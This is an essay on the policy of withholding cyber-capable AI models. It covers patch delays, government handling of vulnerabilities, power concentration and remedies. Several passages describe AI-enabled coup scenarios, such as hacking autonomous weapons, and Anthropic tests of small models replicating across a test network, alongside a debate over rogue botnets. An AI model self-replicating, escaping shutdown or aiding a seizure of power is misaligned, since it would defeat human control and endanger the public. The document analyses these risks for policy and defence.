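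A browser user whose software updates itself might get the fix within a month, long before the open model arrives in July. A large company that tests every update might take six months and finish just as the model arrives. A hospital might need a year, because the flawed program runs a scanner that only the manufacturer may alter. Attackers could use the open model to exploit the flaw in the hospital's scanner for the six months before it is fixed.

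The exposure is the repair time minus the lag, or zero if the repair takes less time than the lag. The table also shows the exposure for AISI's shortest 2026 lag and its longest 2025 lag.

| Time to install the repair | Exposure with a 4-month lag | Exposure with a 6-month lag | Exposure with a 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | None | None |
| 6 months | 2 months | None, but no time to spare | None |
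| 12 months | 8 months | 6 months | 2 months |

The shorter lag makes no difference to the browser user but quadruples the hospital's exposure compared with the ten-month lag. Withholding a model therefore helps quick defenders most, although slow ones may run more important systems. All three defenders are exposed from 1 January to anyone who has the withheld model and chooses to attack.

The calculation assumes that someone with access looks for the flaw. A small company's software may never get that attention, in which case the six months pass without a repair. The calculation also assumes that the repair doesn't help attackers, but it often does. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what each repair was for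 and built attacks that worked against six recent versions of Firefox. With about $1,000 of computing, it could make a web page that let an attacker read files on the computer of anyone who visited it. The hospital in the example might therefore be in danger from the day the open model arrives, even if that model could never have found the flaw unaided.

No collapse has followed GLM-5.3's release so far. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open from the start. He expected more attacks but no sudden jump in danger, and saw little public sign of change a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", then followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view, but he is nervous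 about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He notes that an attack like the one on Firefox still requires the victim to visit the attacker's page.

Lambert is right that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, and his argument is a useful check on predictions of disaster. But a month without visible harm is better evidence about criminals who demand ransoms than about spies. Russia's SolarWinds hackers worked for about nine months before anyone raised the alarm, and a state using GLM-5.3 carefully might not be discovered until 2027.

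### The same model in richer hands

An open-weight release gives a spy agency and a small criminal gang the same model, but the agency can run it far more often. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, a gang with $460 gets ten attempts and an agency with $4.6 million gets 100,000. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the gang would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, while the agency could expect about 1,000 successes. Real attempts can alert the victim, so the agency's advantage would be smaller when attacking a few well-guarded targets than when searching its own copies of a program for flaws.

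More computing power can also improve individual attempts. AISI found that raising the limit on tokens per run helped newer models most. States can also afford the large machines that a model like Kimi K3 needs and the experts to build a harness for it.

An open model also appeals to many agencies because they can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see or control how they use it. A government that the United States would never allow to use Mythos can wait half a year and get a similar open model, without the contractual limits that Anthropic tried to place on the Pentagon.

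## Are the flaws that AI finds repaired or kept for attack?

In spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge a website's certificate and pose as a bank or an email provider. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the flaw now has a fix. An intelligence agency that found such a flaw first would find it harder to decide whether to tell the developers. Telling them would make everyone who used the library safer, including the foreign officials the agency wanted to spy on. The agency could instead keep quiet and collect those officials' passwords with a fake email page, but its own citizens would remain exposed to anyone else who found the flaw.

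### What EternalBlue cost

EternalBlue, an exploit the NSA built for a flaw in Windows file sharing, is the standard example of the risk of keeping a flaw for attack. It could take over a computer across a network without the user opening anything. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue along with other NSA tools and began leaking them in batches. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before the group published EternalBlue.

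Two worms soon used it. WannaCry, which the US and British governments blamed on North Korea, began spreading on 12 May. It locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya, the Russian worm that crippled Maersk, followed on 27 June and spread using stolen passwords as well as the Windows flaw. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* counts both among the most damaging cyberattacks of the past decade.

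The NSA's secrecy was only part of the cause. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days before WannaCry struck and 105 days before NotPetya, but many victims had not installed it. If the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, most of them would probably have had the patch by 2017, and the Shadow Brokers would have had a much less useful exploit to publish.

### How the United States decides

American agencies had an internal procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws or keep them secret before EternalBlue leaked, but the public knew little about it. In November 2017 the United States Government (2017) published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" are the interests at stake). The Washington Times (2017) called this the government's first public explanation of how it makes these decisions, and linked the publication to concern over the lost hacking tools.

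Ten bodies sit on the review board: the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. A White House official directs the process and the NSA runs its secretariat. A flaw goes through these steps:

1. An agency learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. It sends the secretariat a description, a list of affected products, and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it.
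2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day.
3. Members with an interest have five business days to agree or object. Those who object then try to settle the matter with the agency that submitted the flaw.
4. If they can't, the board takes it up. It meets monthly and votes if it cannot reach consensus. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.
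5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the product's maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board favors disclosure by default. It considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how many owners would install a repair. It weighs these defensive concerns against the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations, and asks whether the agency could get the same result another way. It also considers the damage to relations with companies and allies if they learned that the government had known. The board can choose a middle option, such as telling defenders how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

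Six of the board's ten members mainly do work other than spying, fighting or investigating crime, so the board doesn't only represent agencies that want to exploit flaws. But there are large exceptions to its review. Agreements with partners and "sensitive operations" can take a flaw out of the ordinary process, under rules in a classified annex. The agency holding the flaw then reports it to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many such flaws there are. A contract with a private seller can also keep a flaw out of review. In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool to open a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw because it had not bought the technical details.

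The process also doesn't cover the misuse of a product's ordinary features, which is how Volt Typhoon did much of its work. It is an executive branch policy, so a president can change it without asking Congress.

### China's 48-hour rule

China requires companies to tell the government about flaws that American companies could keep between themselves and their customers. Under regulations in force since 1 September 2021, a company doing business in China must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces the deadline to Article 7, and The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* reports the same limit. Researchers may not publish exploit code or send details abroad to anyone except the product's maker.

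The maker can therefore still repair the flaw, but repairs usually take longer than two days, so the ministry will often hold the details of a working zero-day. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the ministry shares the reports with China's national emergency response team, which opens its own database to a group of partners. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The Ministry of State Security also runs a separate database, to which 151 security companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical.

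This shows that Chinese spies can see the reports, but not that they use them. Cary and Del Rosso think the ministry "almost certainly" evaluates its own companies' submissions for offensive use. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, states outright that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days. It thought the rule was a likely cause, but had less than a year of data. The evidence that the spies use the reports is strong but circumstantial, and comes mostly from American sources.

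Beijing has enforced the rule by suspending a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, because the company had not promptly told the ministry about a severe flaw its staff had found in the widely used program Log4j. The European Union has a shorter deadline of 24 hours, but it applies only to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to The Tribune's *What the PHP flaws tell us about China's cyber defence environment*.

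The United States has published a charter explaining how it decides which flaws to keep, but China has published nothing similar. Keeping flaws also endangers China itself. Katie Moussouris, who helped establish the practice of paying researchers for flaws, told The Record that a government that collects unrepaired flaws creates a valuable collection for its adversaries to steal. The NSA had already lost a collection of this kind.

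### What happened to the flaws AI found

Before 2026, AI added little to the supply of known flaws. According to IAPS, an AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and reported finds stayed in the single or double digits for most of 2025. By late May 2026, Anthropic and its partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

The best figures on repair cover Anthropic's scan of open-source software. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives those figures as of 22 May.

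| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the model produced | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 1,726 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 |
| Repaired in the project's own code | 97 |

Maintainers had repaired about 6% of the flaws reported to them, or 0.4% of all the candidates. These figures date from only six weeks after the programme began, and researchers usually give maintainers 90 days, so the share has probably risen since. Even so, flaws were being found faster than they were repaired. Anthropic said flaws were easy to find but hard to fix, and called this a major challenge. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

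The model also overstated how serious some flaws were. It rated eight of 27 catalogued flaws as critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scoring and review by maintainers. To exploit one of the eight, an attacker would already need a privileged internal password. The count of 10,000 serious flaws may therefore be too high, and a maintainer who trusted the ratings would repair some less serious flaws before more serious ones. Reviewers confirmed about 91% of the findings they checked, but those findings were probably among the most promising.

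Another 21,119 candidates had not been reviewed by anyone outside Anthropic. The company had also confirmed some flaws that it had not yet reported because it lacked the staff. Anthropic has given no sign of wanting to use these flaws, but they amount to a stockpile until someone repairs them. A thief who copied the list would get much of what the Shadow Brokers got. The American review process doesn't apply to a private company's list unless the government learns what is on it.

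In China, the state is more closely involved in handling the flaws that AI finds. In June the security company 360 claimed that its AI tool had found 3,432 flaws, 105 of which Chinese authorities had confirmed, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reuters could not verify this. The company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called such tools a national strategic asset, useful for attack as well as defence. Z.ai has taken down its public list of flaws that GLM-5.3 identified and says it will publish future findings through state databases, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Z.ai said the list contained only flaws that were already public, so removing it hid little, but outsiders will now find it harder to see what the model finds.

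### Flaws that an agency finds with a restricted model

The American charter covers any newly discovered flaw the government learns of, by whatever means, so the NSA should submit any zero-day it finds with Mythos for review unless an exception applies. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, runs a similar process that would presumably cover flaws British spies found through their reported access. No public rule in either country appears to deal specifically with flaws found by AI.

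The American process may not be able to handle the number of flaws that AI finds. If an agency's model produced as many candidate flaws in a year as Anthropic's did in a few weeks, and the agency submitted them all, the board would face about 1,900 at each monthly meeting. Most would never reach the board, because the agency would first have to confirm them, but that step creates a loophole. Under the charter, agencies should submit flaws as soon as practicable. An agency short of reviewers could leave thousands of candidates unchecked and confirm one only when it needed it for an operation.

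Anthropic's terms also limit Glasswing members to defensive use of Mythos and let them share what they find with maintainers, regulators and others, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. This permission is weaker than a duty to report, though, and the NSA's access may rest on a separate contract.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

A flaw kept secret for attack loses much of its value when someone else finds and reports it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the think tank RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group of exploit developers. It found that outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile after a year. At that rate, an agency with 100 secret flaws would still have about 94 after one year and 89 after two (100 × 0.943²).

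A Belfer Center study, also from the late 2010s, gave a higher rate, estimating that two or more people independently find 15–20% of flaws within a year. If AI raised the rate to 50% a year, only 25 of the 100 flaws would remain secret after two years. The 50% figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured rediscovery since models became good at finding flaws.

| Rediscovered each year | Still secret after two years | Still usable after two years against an owner who installs repairs a year late |
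|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 89 | 94 |
| 20% (Belfer Center, upper estimate) | 64 | 80 |
| 50% (assumed) | 25 | 50 |

The last column assumes that the maker issues a repair on the day of rediscovery. A flaw still works against the slow owner after two years if nobody else had found it by the end of the first year. At the 50% rate, the slow owner is vulnerable to twice as many of the agency's flaws as an owner who updates immediately.

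The calculation treats every flaw as equally easy to find, which is unlikely. It also counts only the exploits lost because someone else found the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart found that a quarter of exploits last no more than about 18 months once all causes are included, such as a maker rewriting the code for unrelated reasons. Their 5.7% figure also leaves out any flaw that a rival agency found and kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of secrecy worry most about this case, because the public stays exposed while two governments can exploit the same flaw.

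### Why defenders' access matters

How often flaws are rediscovered depends partly on how many people are looking. If the NSA alone had Mythos, the flaws the agency found would probably stay secret for a long time. When 200 other organisations scan their own software with the same model, they are likely to find some of the same flaws, and their repairs go to every user, including those in Beijing and Tehran. Sharing a model widely with defenders therefore reduces what any agency can gain by hoarding flaws, even if the agency keeps its own access.

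An agency can respond by finding more flaws. To keep 100 in stock, it has to replace about six a year at RAND's rate and 50 a year at the higher rate, which means finding them nearly nine times as fast. A good model might make that possible. The developers Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, while Anthropic did this for a known flaw in the Linux kernel in under a day, for less than $2,000. If so, a steady supply would matter more than hoarding, which would favour whoever has the best model and the most computing power.

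Slow repair also keeps known flaws useful to the agency. In a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity body, 45% of companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to apply critical repairs to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). Some of this delay is sensible, because a bad update can disable a hospital's scanner just as a hack can. ENISA warns that automated updates can break systems and that checking AI-written repairs may cause delays.

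A pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, shows how these delays add up. Security researchers found the flaws with the help of AI models, and an attacker could use them to run code on a web server without logging in. According to Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, researchers at one firm alerted PHP's developers in August 2026, and the developers had a fix ready in late October. But Amazon had detected an attempted break-in using the flaws days before the announcement, and some governments and companies took their websites offline. It is unclear whether the attackers found the flaws themselves or learned of them from the repair work.

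The internet-scanning company Censys found that a week after the disclosure, owners in the United States had repaired just over a quarter of their exposed services, while owners in China had repaired only 4%. About three-quarters of the identifiable PHP installations in China run outdated software, which may explain much of the difference. An agency that had kept these flaws for its own use could still have attacked nearly all the exposed services in China that week, and almost three-quarters of those in the United States.

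## Does withholding cyber-capable models concentrate power?

Withholding a model gives defenders a head start on criminals, which matters because software vulnerabilities take a long time to fix. Critics reply that it also leaves the developer and its home state with a capability that nearly everyone else lacks. Both arguments can be right about the same model, because withholding it protects people from criminals but leaves them exposed to attacks by the developer or that state.

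### What withholding prevents

Few governments can run large hacking campaigns, and other states can threaten them with sanctions or retaliation. Criminals are far more numerous and harder to identify, and many live where the police leave them alone. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that most companies have escaped serious attacks mainly because criminals lacked skilled labour. A break-in took a skilled person's time, skilled people could often earn a good living legally, and the police caught some of those who chose crime. AI weakens all three limits. It can make arrests less likely because investigators look for reused code and regular working hours, while a model can write new code for each victim and work around the clock.

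Lower costs would make many more victims worth attacking. Suppose a small company would pay a $50,000 ransom. If an attempt takes $5,000 of a specialist's time, a gang needs a 10% chance of success to break even. AISI estimates that one long attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46. At that price, the gang needs less than a 0.1% chance. This calculation leaves out the cost of collecting the money and the risk of prison.

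Murphy and Stone infer that labour was the limit from indirect evidence, since many companies were poorly protected but there were few damaging attacks. Another possible explanation is that criminals held back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as attackers multiply, and that attackers often misjudge the damage they will do. Computing power could be another limit. Kevin Hamlen, a security researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, says in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that criminals won't pose the full danger until they have enough computing power for long enough. This limit probably restricts mass campaigns more than single attacks, given that one working exploit cost $20.40 in Anthropic's experiment.

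Defenders also need time, though some can use it much better than others. Murphy and Stone draw on earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra spending on both sides helps attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. A defender who searches a little will probably miss the flaw that an attacker finds, but a thorough search can find nearly all the flaws, because a program that doesn't change contains a limited number. Google can search that thoroughly, but "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install updates late, cannot. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

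Even a large company can be in this position. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, software that the credit-reporting company Equifax used to build web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax's staff installed the fix within days but missed one old application. Chinese state hackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed in late July. An audit years earlier had recommended that the company keep an accurate inventory of its systems, which would probably have revealed the forgotten application.

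AI could have compiled that inventory from network traffic. But every company uses a different mix of systems, so someone has to adapt the tool to them and pay to keep it running. Murphy and Stone therefore expect trailing-edge organisations to face better attackers well before they can use better defences. They also expect these organisations to benefit indirectly when a large supplier fixes its own products. Withholding a model for six months helps them mostly through those fixes, and does little for old or custom-built software that no supplier maintains.

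Murphy and Stone wrote in August 2025, before any model matched Mythos Preview. They predicted a sharp rise in attacks, which had not clearly begun a month after GLM-5.3's release. The evidence supports their account of slow organisations better than their forecast of when attackers will exploit those organisations.

### What a state gains

By making hacking cheaper, a cyber-capable model could let the leading intelligence agencies run many more operations. Supporters of withholding such models can argue that it shifts little power between governments and everyone else, because these agencies could already break into most targets they cared about, while a model could give criminals abilities they never had. This is a fair point about any single operation, but it does not account for the value of running many more.

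Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official who works on cyber policy, called Mythos "revolutionary warfare" in May 2026, according to MeriTalk, and said the United States had a strategic advantage because its companies led the field. Lyons was also asking industry for closer cooperation, which gave him a reason to stress the stakes. At the same event, Travis Rosiek of Rubrik, a company that sells data-recovery products, claimed that AI gives untrained people the tools of a nation state. If that were true, wide release would weaken states' advantage over everyone else, but an untrained person would still lack an intelligence agency to choose targets, run spies inside a ministry or make use of stolen secrets.

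A state with these models may also need fewer people who could refuse its orders. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in an essay quoted by Platformer, writing that autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He was worried about surveillance and autonomous killing, but the argument also applies to hacking, because a person told to break into an opposition leader's phone and read the messages could refuse.

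Suppose a government needs 40 specialists to hack its domestic opponents, and each has a 5% chance of exposing the campaign within a year. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will expose it (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If a model did nine-tenths of the work, the government might need only four specialists, and the chance would fall to 19%. It would probably fall further if officials chose the four for their loyalty.

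Human staff may never have been as strong a check on state hacking as this suggests. Whoever hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone in Poland evidently found willing staff, and outside researchers, not insiders, discovered the hacking. A model that runs on the developer's servers might even add witnesses, since the company can see how customers use it. But an agency can exclude most of those witnesses by running the model on a classified network.

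### Seizing power at home

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what could happen if only a few people had access to such a model. People trying to seize power illegally have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or warn others. The paper argues that advanced AI could replace many of these people. It lists hacking among the capabilities that could enable a coup, along with weapons design, strategic planning and persuasion.

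In one scenario, company executives or government officials could gain exclusive access to the best AI systems, perhaps by claiming that security requires it. They could then use AI to hack into the military's autonomous weapons and take control of them. They might not need to capture the whole military, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

This argument depends on four demanding conditions. The AI must be much better than human experts, and its owners must have a large lead, which Davidson and colleagues think could come from AI that automates AI research. The armed forces must already rely heavily on autonomous weapons that can be hacked, and people outside the group must be unable to stop it in time. Not all of these conditions held in 2026. A rival developer matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests within about three weeks, and armies still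 relied mostly on human soldiers.

A coup in which hacking plays a smaller role requires fewer assumptions. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a small group might only need to disrupt important infrastructure at the right moment. For instance, plotters could cut off legislators' phones on the day of the coup attempt. The group would need fewer technical experts than before, which makes some kinds of coup more plausible.

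Gartzke argues that temporary damage achieves little without an army nearby. That is less reassuring when a government turns on its own legislature, because it already has police and soldiers in the capital and a few hours of confusion could be enough. But some of those forces would still have to obey, and hacking phones would not make them do so. Exclusive access to hacking ability therefore seems more useful to leaders who already command loyal forces than to a company executive who has none.

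Giving many companies access to a model, as Project Glasswing does, makes it harder for any one group to monopolise its capabilities. If someone inside one company tried to misuse the model to gain power, dozens of other companies would have the same model, and any of them might find and fix the vulnerabilities the plotter needed. The forum post still treats the partners' privileged access to Mythos as an important part of the problem, because they run some of the world's most valuable infrastructure. But the danger is greater when one agency or a few executives have a much better version than the partners do.

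### Who gets to choose

Rival states fall behind when American companies withhold a model, and many American officials would count that as a success. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, thinks withholding models could weaken the American advantage. It argues that the June export order on Anthropic's models gave other countries a reason to build their own or find other suppliers, because it showed that Washington could cut them off without explaining why. Most countries can't afford their own frontier model, but they can adopt a Chinese open-weight one. The United States might then lose influence over its allies' systems after having the better tool for only about half a year.

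Allied countries without the model still receive fixes for widely used software such as Windows or Chrome. They get less help with software that only they use, such as a tax authority's own database, because the defenders given the model have no reason to examine it. An intelligence agency with the model might have a very good reason to examine that software.

Anthropic favoured defenders whose failure could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to limit the worst damage, but it lets a private company decide whose systems get attention first, including in countries where it is not accountable to anyone. A government's choice would not necessarily be fairer. In April the White House reportedly blocked access for about 70 more companies, partly to protect its own supply of Mythos. Developers also know which software is widely used and can act faster than an international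 body.

*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, argues that AI developers helped bring government control on themselves. It says Anthropic and other companies spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and calling for controls on its spread, with themselves as its responsible guardians. But if AI is that dangerous, an elected government has a better claim than a company to control it. On this account, the US government agreed with the developers about the danger but not about who should be in charge. The institution also sees commercial motives in the comparison, since strict controls would keep competitors out.

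The developers' position does have the weakness this argument describes, but it is harder to show that their words caused the government's actions. The institution was writing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A military that wanted fewer restrictions from a supplier could have made the same demand without any talk of proliferation. Even if the nuclear comparison is right, it supports control by law at least as well as control by a minister's letter, since democracies with nuclear weapons normally have statutes governing them.

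R Street warns that once a government has used an export order this way, any later administration can use one against any developer it finds inconvenient. A company that withholds a model to keep it from criminals may therefore also be keeping it where the company's home government can most easily take control of it. The government could also shut down a publicly available hosted model this way, but not one that people had already downloaded.

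### Practitioners who think the danger is overstated

Many security specialists doubt the more dramatic warnings. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, able to take over the entire internet. Johnson (2026) reports a strong reaction in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, said this was "not a credible warning", because Amodei had not explained how the botnet would spread, survive or escape the police. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne accepted that recent break-ins by AI agents were serious, but thought people were using them as an excuse to predict doom.

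Matt Tait, who once worked at GCHQ, pointed out that Anthropic's best models need what are in effect supercomputers, so they could not copy themselves onto ordinary computers. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News that no single flaw would give an attacker control of the whole internet, because it consists of many networks with equipment from different makers.

Anthropic replied in October with experiments on much smaller models, of 30 billion parameters or fewer. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), these models could do many of the separate tasks needed to copy themselves but struggled to complete the whole process reliably, though they did spread across a simplified test network. This weakens Tait's objection, but a model small enough to run on cheap devices is also less capable at hacking. Martin saw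 "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was reasonable to study but said nobody knew how likely it was.

These critics mostly reject the idea of a runaway AI, which is a different danger from a government using a model as intended. Misra's point about diversity, for example, does not protect a minister whose phone a spy wants to break into. But if the critics are right about hacking more generally, the arguments for and against withholding are both somewhat weaker, because criminals would gain less from a public release and a state would gain less from being one of the few to have the model.

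Some critics have commercial interests too. SentinelOne sells the kind of protection that Guerrero-Saade recommends, just as Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful. Martin's demand for a step-by-step explanation is useful regardless of who makes it, and it applies equally to the coup scenario.

### Four ways to distribute one model

The effects are easier to compare if the model stays the same and only its users change. The hypothetical model is about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and an open-weight equivalent will appear in six months. "Public release" means anyone can use its full cyber capabilities, and "nobody" means even the developer stops using it. The entries are reasoned estimates, since no one has tried all four options with one model.

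| Who gets the model | Criminals | Home state | Rival states | Dependent states | Home population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (public release) | Gain at once, especially skilled groups | Gains, but has no special access | Gain at once | Gain at once, though a hosted model can be cut off | More crime before repairs arrive; more people looking for flaws |
| Chosen defenders | Wait about six months | May get access too, but loses some secret flaws to repairs | Get the repairs without the model | Get repairs to common software; a few get access | Safer where updates are quick; slow organisations gain less |
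| Home state only | Wait about six months | Gains most | More exposed to spying, and unable to search their own systems with it | More exposed, and reliant on the home state for warnings | Few repairs unless agencies report flaws; more exposed to surveillance |
| Nobody | Wait for another model | Keeps its existing abilities | May overtake if their developers continue | Little change at first | No repairs from this model, and less preparation for the next |

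Giving the model only to the home state is worse for most people than giving it to chosen defenders. Both options delay criminals' access equally, but giving it to defenders leads to many more repaired flaws. The main argument for restricting it to the state is that repairs also protect the state's rivals, which matters if the state expects to fight one of them soon. An agency that made this argument would be asking its own citizens to accept vulnerable hospitals and banks so that the state could get into foreign networks more easily.

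Withholding a model is harder to compare with releasing it publicly. Public release would end the home state's special access six months early and would help a dependent state that has good engineers but no contacts at Anthropic. It would also give criminals the model six months earlier, while many owners were still installing patches. Someone who trusts the home state's courts and fears ransomware would reasonably choose to withhold the model. The choice is less obvious for a journalist whose own government buys spyware, because a release would help both criminals and the researchers who protect journalists.

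Giving nobody access to a cyber-capable model avoids concentrating power only while other developers also withhold theirs. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 suggests that could be a matter of weeks. If Anthropic had withheld its model from everyone, it would have given up its early repairs for a short delay, unless a treaty or law had stopped its competitors.

The Mythos case in 2026 combined the second and third rows, since both the NSA and the chosen defenders had the model. Any remedy therefore has to address both the state's own use and the choice of partners.

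### What the remedies would change

The simplest remedy is to give more defenders access. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities with several independent groups so that no small group has exclusive access. Wider access would reduce the agency's stock of secret flaws and help fix software the first partners ignored. But every new member adds people who might leak or misuse the model, and many of the organisations most in need could do little with it unless they also received money and staff.

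Murphy and Stone propose some of that help. They want governments to pay for security audits at small organisations and let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence, under a legal standard for reasonable protection. They also advise each company to put one senior person in charge of security and measure how long it takes to install security updates. These measures would do more for a hospital that is slow to update its systems than an account with Anthropic would. But specialists are scarce, small firms may not know they could be sued, and a rushed update can stop a hospital's equipment. None of these measures directly restrains the home state, although better protection makes citizens harder for anyone to spy on.

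The guaranteed access that Woodward and Rogoyski want for dependent states would let allies keep defending their systems during a dispute with Washington, if the US government honoured the guarantee. R Street similarly calls for durable and predictable rules. Anthropic could make it harder to cut off access by storing a copy of the weights in an allied country, but the weights could then be stolen from there too, and the US government might refuse an export licence. Guaranteed access would also give more intelligence agencies use of the models, and could spread power among governments without benefiting their citizens.

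Outsiders can restrain the home state only if they know what the agency does with the model. Davidson and colleagues recommend stronger oversight of frontier AI projects, with technical experts working for the legislature as well as the executive. An agency could log who used the model, against which target and under whose authority, and send a court or legislative committee copies that the agency's leaders could not alter. These logs would partly replace the check lost in the earlier example, where 36 specialists can no longer object because they no longer take part.

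Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, recommends monitoring AI agents and limiting their permissions, according to Johnson. He is concerned about agents that misbehave, but the monitoring records could also help catch officials who misuse agents. Agencies would object that a second copy of the logs puts secret operations at risk. The objection has some force, since the NSA has lost control of its own tools before. Overseers can also lose their independence. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. Overseers also need rules to enforce, and Platformer points out that no American regulation sets standards for AI-assisted surveillance. Without such rules, much of the spying recorded in even a perfect log might be legal.

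Developers could also name state users, including their own government, in their safety frameworks. Davidson and colleagues come close to this by recommending rules against helping with coups, both in the instructions that govern a model's behaviour and in government contracts. A cyber threshold that covered state users would require the developer to test how much the model helps a trained team and to set conditions before an agency gets access. It might, for example, allow an agency to test its own networks but require a court order for any use against people in its own country.

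The developer would be setting limits on a customer that can punish it. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions in its Pentagon contract and became the first American company to receive the supply-chain label. While each company writes its own rules, a competitor might accept the work without conditions. A framework that covered only government employees could also miss contractors doing the same work. Lyons said at the May event that the Pentagon was considering whether private companies could carry out parts of its cyber mission, with some tasks reserved for the military.
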